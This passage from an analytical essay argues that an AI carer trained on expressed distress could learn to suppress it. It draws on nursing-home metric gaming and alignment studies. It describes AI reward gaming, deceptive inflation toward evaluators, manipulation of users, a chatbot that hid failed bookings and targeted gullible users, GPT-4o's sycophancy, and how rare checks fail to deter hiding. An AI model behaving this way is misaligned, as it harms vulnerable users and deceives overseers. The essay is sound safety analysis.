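An opioid that stops a patient's pain relieves her distress, in the sense used here, and her good rating accurately reflects that relief. If she later becomes addicted, the rating won't reflect it because she has already filled in the survey. Dropping the questions about pain removed one possible incentive to overprescribe, but a hospital that leaves its patients in pain now loses points only if they rate it lower on other questions.

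### Satisfaction and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reported a more alarming finding from a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Four questions asked whether doctors listened well, explained things well, showed respect and spent enough time, and a fifth asked for an overall rating of care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into one score and compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied.

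The most satisfied patients spent 9% more on prescription drugs the following year and were more likely to go into hospital, though slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied were 26% more likely to die over an average of 3.9 years (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments they don't need, some of which do harm. Doctors also have to raise unwelcome subjects, such as a patient's drinking, but may avoid them if their pay depends on ratings. The same worry applies to chatbots trained on user ratings.

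Illness might explain the link, because sick people see more of their doctors, come to rely on them and rate them highly, and also die sooner. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of care. When they left out people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their health as poor, the extra risk of death rose to 44%. That makes illness a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a survey can miss a lot about how ill someone is.

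Much the same team later repeated the work with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). This time they looked only at the 907 deaths during the two years of the survey. After they adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. The link appeared only when they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were. The odds of death were then 57% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied.

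This pattern could arise without any harm from doctors. Someone who rates her doctor generously may rate her own health generously too. If two women both call their health good, the one who is easier to please may be sicker, and adjusting for self-rated health would then make satisfaction look dangerous. But the link did not weaken when the team also adjusted for prescriptions, hospital stays and other signs of illness that depend less on a person's mood, so generous rating is probably not the whole explanation.

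The link also held only for women. There is no obvious reason why unnecessary treatment would kill satisfied women but not satisfied men, and Jerant and colleagues suspect that something about the women themselves is responsible. By contrast, a literature review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, found that better patient experience was associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals.

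So there is no good case that satisfying patients makes them more likely to die, but there is reason to doubt that satisfaction scores mainly measure care. Jerant and colleagues note that in most studies that compared the two, differences between patients explained more of the variation in satisfaction than differences between clinicians did. A carer could therefore raise her score considerably by looking after people who are easy to please.

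### Who is missing from the surveys

Neither mortality study included anyone in a nursing home, because the national survey covers only people who live outside institutions. Surveys designed for nursing homes also exclude some residents. CoreQ, a short satisfaction questionnaire for American homes, leaves out long-stay residents who score 7 or less out of 15 on a standard memory test, the range that indicates severe impairment. It also leaves out residents in hospice care and those with a court-appointed guardian.

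There are sound reasons to exclude severely impaired residents from a satisfaction survey. A resident who can't follow a question can't give a useful answer, and staff who help her to answer may steer her. But these exclusions can make a score look far more representative than it is. Suppose a home has 100 residents, 35 of whom are too impaired to take part. Of the other 65, 40 return the questionnaire and 36 of them say they are satisfied. The home can then advertise 90% satisfaction, though only 36 of its 100 residents have said they are satisfied.

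Staff are also most likely to treat the distress of these 35 people as a behaviour problem. A sedative might even add a resident to this group by dulling her memory enough to bring her score down to 7. She would then drop out of the survey, much as residents diagnosed with schizophrenia dropped out of the antipsychotic measure.

Relatives can answer instead, and they may notice things a resident has stopped noticing. But a daughter who visits on Sunday afternoons will not see what happens during the rest of the week, and if her mother is quiet when she visits, she may well think the home is doing a good job.

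### Why residents and families don't complain

Few complaints may mean that a home looks after its residents well, or that its residents can't complain. *Failing to Complain* (Bhattacharyya, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) compared American nursing homes using national data from 2017. The tenth of homes with the smallest share of residents with dementia received more complaints than homes in the middle of the range, and inspectors substantiated more of them. The tenth with the largest share had fewer substantiated complaints.

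Homes that specialise in dementia may provide better dementia care. They were less likely to be for-profit or to belong to a chain, which might support that explanation, but they also had fewer staff hours, which makes exceptionally good care less likely. Memory loss could explain the result more directly. If an aide handles a woman roughly on Monday evening and she has forgotten by Tuesday, she can't report it. Even if her daughter sees a bruise and complains, the inspector has no witness who can describe what happened, so he may be unable to substantiate the complaint.

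Residents who do remember may be afraid to speak. In *Choice on the menu in residential aged care*, a study of food in Australian homes, participants described holding back complaints, or knowing others who did, for fear of retribution. Some residents also worry that management will close the home if there are too many complaints. In *PReSaFe*, a study of why patients do or don't report safety problems, a hospital patient complained about a painful epidural. The nurse who had given it lost her job, and the ward sister blamed the patient. The patient had to keep returning to the same ward and said, "You just don't complain anymore." Other patients in the study weren't worried about reprisals.

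Relatives have similar fears. Most of those interviewed for *Relatives’ experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes* were afraid to give staff negative feedback, although only a few said that staff had retaliated by giving worse care. Families can therefore be afraid to complain even in a home where staff have never punished anyone. Rumour may be enough to frighten people. An older person interviewed for *Portuguese Older Persons’ Views about Living in a Nursing Home* had heard that homes give residents who object pills to make them sleep. This was hearsay, but someone who believes it will hesitate to make even a minor complaint.

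Other relatives hold back because they want to stay on good terms with the staff. In the British study *Stakeholder Perspectives on Identifying and Managing Comorbid Health Conditions*, one relative wanted the home to do more to prevent falls but found raising it "a very delicate thing". The relatives in *Family carers’ involvement strategies in response to sub-optimal health services* made formal complaints only after other approaches had failed. One complained to the County Medical Officer after their mother kept coming home from respite care with injuries that staff couldn't explain. A regulator who counts formal complaints will miss the problems that families settled informally or gave up on.

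These are small interview studies, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to take part. We can learn from them why residents and relatives keep quiet, but not how many complaints go unmade. Every American state also has a long-term care ombudsman, an advocate who takes up residents' complaints. An ombudsman who visits homes can hear from people who would never write to a regulator, but she will still tend to get fewer cases from homes she seldom visits.

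### A worse home with fewer complaints

The number of complaints is the number of problems multiplied by the chance that each one leads to a complaint. In the invented example below, Home A has mostly alert residents with families nearby. Home B has mostly residents with advanced dementia and few visitors.

| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems in a year | 40 | 100 |
| Share that someone notices and remembers | 80% | 40% |
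| Share of those where the person knows how to complain | 75% | 50% |
| Share of those where the person dares to | 50% | 30% |
| Complaints | 12 | 6 |

Home B has two and a half times as many problems as Home A but half as many complaints. In Home A, 30% of problems lead to a complaint, compared with 6% in Home B. Since substantiated complaints count against a home's star rating, Home B could receive the better rating.

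Home B could cut its complaints from six to three by preventing half of its problems, or by frightening people so that only 15% dare to complain instead of 30%. If a new manager persuaded residents and families that it was safe to speak up, and 60% dared to, complaints would double to 12 without any change in the care, and a regulator who looked only at the total would penalise her.

Real complaint figures are ambiguous for the same reason. *Nursing Facility Responses to Growing Consumer Complaints* (Applebaum, Bowblis and colleagues, 2024) reports that nursing home complaints in Ohio rose by 40% between 2016 and 2021. It treats the rise as a sign that residents and families are dissatisfied, and links complaints to staffing levels and turnover. Care was probably part of the cause, but more people may also have learned how to complain. The complaints put a heavy strain on inspectors, who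 in one recent year completed fewer than 40% of Ohio's required inspections on time. The state, like the homes, therefore has a reason to welcome a fall in complaints, whatever the cause.

### Software that calms an angry voice

Companies can now change how a complaint sounds to the person who receives it. In February 2026 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank launched SoftVoice, which alters callers' voices in real time so that angry callers sound calmer to call-centre operators (SoftBank, 2026). It adjusts features such as pitch and intensity but leaves the words unchanged. In tests, it reduced a measure of how angry callers sounded by more than 30%. SoftBank originally called the system "Emotion Canceling" (SoftBank, 2024).

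SoftBank built its voice-softening system to protect staff. Abuse of service workers is a recognised problem in Japan, and the government requires companies to take measures against it from October 2026. An operator who listens to people shout all day has a good claim to some protection, and softening the caller's voice is gentler than hanging up.

Of the four ways to lower a distress score, this is closest to concealing. The caller is as angry as before, for the same reason, and expresses it as loudly, but the operator hears less of the anger. The operator still hears the complaint itself and can still fix the problem, so the concealment is only partial. SoftVoice also plays automated warnings to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. These warnings could suppress distress if a caller with a genuine grievance quietens down or gives up.

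If a company judged its call centre by how angry callers sounded to operators, SoftVoice would improve the result by about a third without helping any callers. The same filter could do more harm in a nursing home. Callers can still say what is wrong, because the software doesn't change their words. Someone with advanced dementia may have few words left, so staff have to judge from her tone whether she is bored, frightened or in pain.

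## The argument that a learning carer would suppress distress

When nursing homes gamed the antipsychotic measure, somebody had to think of adding the diagnoses. An AI carer trained on a score could learn to suppress distress without anyone thinking of it. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. The carer's score depends on expressed distress, whatever the person feels and whatever the cause.
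2. Some of the carer's possible actions lower expressed distress without touching its cause.
3. Some of those actions are cheaper or surer than looking for the cause.
4. Training makes the actions that score best more likely.
5. Neither the person nor the overseer corrects the record.

If all five hold, training will push the carer towards suppressing distress. Each holds only to some degree, so an objection that partly succeeds still weakens the push.

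The general version of this argument comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which contrasts goals that are easy to measure over a short time with goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't help Bob decide whether he ought to vote for her, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Christiano draws the same contrast between improving someone's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live a good life. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that improve whatever we can measure. He predicts, for example, that law enforcement will drive down complaints, eventually in part by suppressing them.

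Christiano describes a whole society slowly losing control of its direction. The argument about carers is much narrower and could be right even if he is wrong about that.

### What the score depends on

The first premise is true of any score based on crying, calm or complaints, but a developer doesn't have to use such a score. The reward could depend on whether a nurse examined the woman's hip, or whether she slept and ate. Where someone can supply such facts reliably, the premise is false and the argument fails. But these facts arrive slowly, and somebody has to collect them. More sensors don't necessarily help, because a wristband that detects restlessness would record a sedated woman as calm.

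Before a carer is trained, crying is often a good enough guide to misery, because misery is what usually makes people cry. It stops being a reliable guide once the carer can act on the crying directly. Maximising a proxy doesn't always do harm, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses the conditions under which it does. In care, the condition that matters most is whether the carer can reduce the crying without relieving the misery.

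### What a carer that cannot prescribe can do

Drugs have been the most effective way to quieten nursing home residents, and chatbots generally can't prescribe them. Utah has begun to make exceptions. Since January 2026, a chatbot called Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions there under a scheme that lets officials waive laws for AI companies. Doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board still asked for the programme to stop.

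State officials refused, and a second company, Legion Health, plans to start renewing psychiatric prescriptions by the end of the year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*. Legion's system will handle only patients who are stable on a drug, and it can't start a drug or change a dose. It also can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Under those rules, it could not sedate the woman who cries at six or keep her on an antipsychotic that a doctor had started.

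A carer can suppress distress without drugs. It can change the subject whenever a resident mentions her hip, tell her that a nurse is coming when it hasn't called one, or tell her that she is upsetting the others. If the score counts only crying during conversations, the carer can end the conversation when she starts to cry.

An AI carer that advises staff can affect prescriptions without writing any. In summarising Marjorie Tingley's behaviour logs, for example, it could leave out that every incident happened while someone was handling her. A doctor who read the summary might well order a sedative, lawfully and in good faith. The limits on prescribing are worth keeping because they reduce the harm an AI carer can do, but they don't make the second premise false.

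Distraction can also be good care, as with the painful wound dressing. A rule against it would therefore prevent good care as well as bad, and a score based on crying doesn't measure the difference.

### Whether suppressing distress scores better

Looking for the cause of distress often fails. Suppose the woman's crying adds 3 points of recorded distress on a typical evening, and the carer's score is the number of points it removes. If looking for the cause clears the distress 60% of the time, the expected score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If quietening her clears the signs of distress 90% of the time, the expected score for that evening is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is 50% higher, even though quietening her never removes the cause.

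The figures could easily be reversed. Thirst is easy to find and quick to fix, and a thirsty woman may be hard to distract. The third premise depends on the person and the cause, so it will be true of only some residents.

There is a better objection, which is that an untreated cause will produce distress again tomorrow. A carer that removes the cause on Monday gets the full 3 points on every later evening without doing anything. Suppose the carer looks again each evening until it succeeds, always with a 60% chance. The chance that the cause is still there after $n$ evenings is $0.4^n$, and the expected totals are

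$$\text{looking: } 3n - 2(1 - 0.4^n) \qquad \text{quietening: } 2.7n$$

| Evenings scored | Looking for the cause | Quietening her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| 14 | 40.0 | 37.8 |

From the seventh evening, looking for the cause scores higher than suppressing the distress. If a developer scored this carer over a fortnight, training would favour finding the painful hip, even without an inspector. This is a serious weakness in the argument, and it gives developers a reason to score carers over longer periods.

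This doesn't always work, though. A carer rewarded at every turn, or at the end of each conversation, learns nothing from the seventh evening. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If the carer can find the cause in 60% of people and never finds it in the rest, looking still earns only 1.8 an evening and never catches up. A resident may also give up asking or become too ill to protest, and her later scores will then look fine even though the cause remains.

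### When the carer can change the feelings that judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to think about a resident who gives up asking. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, a fixed function $R$ gives the reward for each action. They replace it with $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$. If each moment counts according to how the person judges it at the time, training maximises

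$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The system can increase this total by doing things the person likes, or by turning her into someone who is easier to please.

In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It ends up supporting her bad diet. Alice is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

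Better sensors might reveal that Alice is silent and miserable, but if she has stopped wanting what she used to want, even a perfect measure of her feelings would not reveal a problem. The argument therefore extends beyond its first premise.

A longer scoring period can make this worse. Suppose the resident who asks every day to go into the garden gets upset when she comes back indoors, so the carer loses 1 point for each outing. If the carer refuses to take her, it loses 3 points a day, but after ten days she stops asking. Over those ten days, it would lose 30 points by refusing and 10 by taking her out. Over sixty days, it would still lose only 30 by refusing, but 60 by taking her out. So the carer would learn to take her out if it were scored over ten days, and to refuse if it were scored over sixty.

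Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple class of cases in which the system can change the person once and permanently. If the change raises the average reward afterwards, a long enough horizon will always make it worthwhile. But they also describe cases like the untreated hip, where a longer horizon helps. For example, misleading headlines get clicks today but lose a website its readers' trust later, and avoiding them was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

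They then compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing judgements should count. Using her final judgement leaves the system free to change her, while using her initial judgement can keep her from changing at all. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the time. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as an AI that does nothing. This is a strict test of whether she would endorse the result, and in some of their examples only doing nothing passes.

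### Whether training would find these actions

Developers usually build an AI carer from a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and that they have already trained to be helpful and honest. Such a system may never scold a crying woman. The kind of training described earlier compares the system's own attempts, so it can't strengthen an action that the system never tries.

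That is a good reason to doubt that a carer would learn cruelty, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would learn to suppress distress, because much suppression looks like ordinary kindness. Every decent carer occasionally says "Let's not worry about that now." A well-meaning system will say it in some of its attempts, the woman will stop talking about her hip, and those attempts will score well. Training only has to make the remark more frequent. The system never has to say anything that would shock a person reading the conversation.

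Earlier training may also influence a system's behavior less after a lot of training on rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in such training, after giving each version different beliefs about what its grader rewards. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, and in 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap between the two conditions was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

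These results are mixed. The late version was the more honest of the two when it expected a reward for honesty, but its honesty depended more on the grader. A carer like that would protect the woman with the painful hip for as long as it believed that its score depended on her hip. A little training on crying might do no harm. The harm will depend largely on how long developers train a system on a crude score and how strongly they penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour.

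### What the evaluator doesn't see

The fifth premise concerns the people who could correct the record. Many residents can't, and the figures on complaints show why, so an overseer usually has to. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what happens when an overseer sees only part of what a system did. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's attempts and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer.

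Lang and colleagues distinguish two quantities. The true return $G$ is how good the whole sequence of events really was, by the evaluator's own standards. The other, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is how good it looks, meaning the average value of everything that the evaluator thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems to her. The overestimation error is the amount by which things look better than they are:

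$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to another policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent average return are both higher. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

The paper's main example is an AI system that installs software on someone's computer. The system can add a short command that hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. An evaluator who sees a blank log can't tell whether the installation failed or the system never attempted it. The same structure and numbers apply to an AI carer.

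Suppose the carer brings the woman her supper, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there, or it can also ask about her hip and try to help. If the attempt works, it adds 10 points. If it fails, she ends the evening more upset than before, which subtracts 5 points, and the record shows that she was upset. The carer's third option is to ask about her hip and, if the attempt fails, hush her so that the record shows only a quiet supper. Hushing her makes the failure worse for her by a further $r$ points.

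An evaluator who reads of a quiet supper doesn't know which kind of evening it was. Let $h$ be her suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure. She will value the evening at $1 - h(5 + r)$ on average, while an open failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hushing the woman therefore looks better whenever

$$1 - h(5 + r) > -4, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

If $r$ is 5, the carer does better by hiding distress as long as the evaluator's suspicion is below 50%. If she minds hidden distress much more, so that $r$ is 45, hiding it is better only while her suspicion is below 10%. The table uses $r = 5$, a suspicion of 20% and a 60% chance that asking about the hip succeeds.

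| Policy | True return | How it looks | Overestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring supper only | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Ask, and leave failures in the record | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Ask, and hush her after a failure | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

Training will select the third policy because it looks best, even though it is worse for the woman than the second. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of the software example, the system switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the formula predicted.

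An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose that asking the woman about her hip succeeds only 20% of the time, so a quiet supper is the best plan. An evaluator who is 60% suspicious will value a quiet supper at −5. Training will then produce a carer that asks about her hip every evening and usually upsets her, because a blank record looks bad. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", meaning that the system gives up some true return so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. They prove that, if events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

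The model greatly simplifies people by assuming that they calculate averages over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators don't do this, but evaluators' beliefs do affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people changed both what they believed about an AI agent and which of its actions they preferred.

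Lang and colleagues also simplify by assuming that the system can't directly tell the evaluator how things went, which makes the model too optimistic about carers. Many AI carers would write the evening's notes themselves, so they could report a quiet supper when a woman had been upset, without even hushing her.

### Whether competent overseers would notice

If the evaluator knew the carer's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the true and apparent returns would be equal on average, and the carer would gain nothing by hiding distress. Real overseers fall short of this, but Grue_Slinky argues in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, that people generally notice when a method gives them something they didn't want.

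The post gives the example of George Dantzig, a mathematician who invented an efficient way to solve optimisation problems in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. The post suggests that people try a new method on all sorts of problems and stop using it where it fails.

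Dantzig was well placed to notice the problem because he set the goal, read the answer and would have had to follow the diet himself. In elder care, a developer sets the goal, an agency reads the scores and a resident lives with the results. The failure is also less obvious than a diet that includes 500 gallons of vinegar, because a home full of silent residents can look well run. CMS noticed the false schizophrenia diagnoses and began to audit them years after the measure entered the star ratings.

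Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, notes that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's system for tracking crime. He thinks tampering by AI systems may be harder to catch because we understand their workings less well. Rohin Shah replied in a comment that we can inspect an AI system far more thoroughly than a person. Another commenter answered that we can at least ask a human newspaper editor why he put a story on the front page.

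Shah has the stronger argument about carers in one respect, because an AI carer can keep a transcript of every word, whereas no one knows what an aide said to a crying woman in her room last March. This is a considerable advantage if someone reads the transcripts and knows enough about the woman to notice what is missing. A reader who doesn't know about her hip will see nothing wrong with a conversation in which the carer cheerfully changes the subject.

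The economist Robin Hanson raises a broader doubt in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, where he says that Christiano's fears don't fit the large, mostly economic literature on agents, the people we pay to act for us. Carlier and Davidson (2020) reply in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the literature does support a more modest worry. If an agent's interests differ from its employer's and the employer can't monitor it perfectly, the agent can gain something at the employer's expense. With perfect monitoring, a contract could penalise every lapse. Hanson's objection may have force against predictions of catastrophe, but the argument about carers depends only on the more modest worry, and nursing homes have already shown that it is realistic.

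### How often someone has to check

An overseer can do more than be suspicious. She can send someone to find out whether the cause of the distress is still there. Return to the carer that scores 1.8 by looking for the cause and 2.7 by quietening the woman. Suppose an independent check finds an unremoved cause with probability $q$, and the carer then loses $P$ points. Quietening never removes the cause, so it loses $qP$ on average. Looking leaves the cause in place 40% of the time, so it loses $0.4qP$. Looking for the cause wins when

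$$1.8 - 0.4qP > 2.7 - qP, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad qP > 1.5$$

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a system does best by being honest if the expected penalty for deception exceeds what it would gain from the evaluator's mistakes, provided the checker's own errors are small enough.

| Chance that a check finds the cause ($q$) | Penalty needed ($P$) |
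|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1.5 |
| 50% | More than 3 |
| 10% | More than 15 |
| 2% | More than 75 |

If checks are rare, the penalties must therefore be very large. Utah's rules for Doctronic illustrate how rare real checks might be. After doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, about 10% of prescriptions are randomly sampled, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that rate, even if every check found the cause, the penalty would have to be more than five times the 3 points of distress at stake.

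A large penalty, such as 15 points, would also fall on a carer that had searched properly for the cause and couldn't find it, whenever someone checked. The carer might learn to avoid residents whose distress is hard to explain. If the checker could recognise and excuse an honest search, $qP$ would have to exceed only 0.9, but she would then have to judge what the carer did as well as whether the hip still hurts.

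Besides, raising the penalty may not work in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides each result by the spread of results in its group, and one terrible result increases that spread. In a group of four attempts, no advantage can fall below about −1.73, however large the penalty. Raising the penalty from 15 points to 150 would barely change what the carer learns from an attempt that somebody checks, and it would not affect attempts that nobody checks. Checking more often would help more. A developer who trains on simulated patients can check every attempt because she decides what is wrong with each patient, but checks become rare with real patients.

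The probability $q$ is the chance that an inspector finds the cause, which is lower than the chance that she looks for it. Suppose she samples one evening in ten but reads only the carer's notes, and can identify the painful hip from them one time in five. Then $q$ is 2%, and the penalty has to exceed 75. If she examined the woman instead and found the pain four times in five, $q$ would be 8%, and a penalty of 19 would be enough.

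## What happens when models are trained on user approval

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some developers train their models on these ratings. A woman whose AI carer reassures her until she stops mentioning her hip might well give it a thumbs up. Researchers first used simulated users to test how this training changes a model, and have separately studied how agreeable chatbots affect real people.

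### A booking assistant that hid its failures

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, to please simulated users. Meta had already trained the model to be safe, and at the start it behaved well in most test conversations.

In each round of training, the model held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The team counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

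The team wrote four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to drink, gamble or steal, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for advice on whether to do something risky, such as trying a cigarette. In a third, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. In these three settings, the model learned to tell people what they wanted to hear or to play down the risks. One user of the therapy chatbot, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, thought of selling medicine from work and replacing it when she won. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

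The fourth setting was a booking assistant for flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Its booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned not to. It often told them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

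This is suppression of a complaint rather than of crying. The user has no ticket and would complain if she knew, and the assistant prevents the complaint by keeping her from finding out. An AI carer does the same thing when it tells a resident a nurse is coming but hasn't called one. The therapy chatbot's encouragement is closer to flattery. It pleases the gambler and either doesn't change his gambling or makes it worse, but it doesn't stop him from saying he is unhappy.

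Training can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces. This model started out well behaved and varied its replies only at random, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues think small differences between harmless replies were enough to reveal which direction earned more reward. They got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

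### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

Few people would approve of a therapist encouraging them to gamble, so the team reran the therapy setting with users who mostly preferred sound advice and only 2% who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving everyone else sound advice. It told them apart using a short profile of each user, which described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

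Reducing such users to 2% gave little protection, because a model that can recognise them can treat them differently without losing approval from the other 98%. The model could also learn to distinguish users by profiles that didn't mention gullibility. When half the users rewarded encouragement and their profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to encourage those who liked red. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and in 20% of conversations with the others.

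An AI carer trained to keep residents calm could learn to look for the cause of distress when a resident keeps raising it, and to quiet residents who let the subject drop. Residents with poor memories would let it drop most often. The carer's average score would look good, and an inspector who read fifty conversations at random might find only one that went wrong.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

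One of the two ways the team tried to prevent this was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests were poor at finding the problem in any case, since a model trained with 2% of users rewarding harm scored about the same as it had before training.

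The other safeguard was a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The team tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried counting the conversations it rejected as thumbs down. These filters often helped, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from learning to confirm bookings that didn't exist, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Some American nursing homes probably made a similar switch when they replaced antipsychotics with anticonvulsants.

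In the therapy setting, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the same behaviour from borderline ones it missed. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when the team had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

All the users were simulated, and some behaved oddly. In the advice setting, those who took the risk had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The booking tool never worked. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that models can learn such behaviour, not to estimate how often they would. The 2% result supports that aim, since only a few real people would need to rate in this way. But real people are less consistent than a simulator following a prompt, which would probably slow the learning.

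A more serious limit is that most conversations lasted one or two turns, so no simulated traveller discovered at the airport that she had no ticket and then changed her rating. Scoring over a longer period might have rewarded honesty. The team did try conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but training at that length was too unstable for the result to be conclusive.

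### The GPT-4o update

Real users' ratings contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025. An updated version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the failure. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much.

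OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that this change and others together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings contributed. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the simulated experiment, but much better evidence that a large developer can make this mistake with a real product.

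Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process. It launched the model because of the good results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. That supports the view that competent overseers notice when a method gives them something they didn't want. But gushing praise is easy to notice, and many of the people receiving it could report it. An AI carer that gently changes the subject with a woman who has dementia would attract much less attention.

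In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help where people tire of flattery or it leads to regret, but it won't help where a person's standards fall over time, as they did for the resident who stopped asking to go into the garden.

### Flattering advice and the unmade apology

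Feeling better about a quarrel can make a person less likely to mend it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 chatbot models sided with people who asked for advice. On average, the models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

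The models came from the GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families, among others. Developers have since released several generations of successors, so these rates show how common flattery was then and are not a guide to how a model behaves in late 2026.

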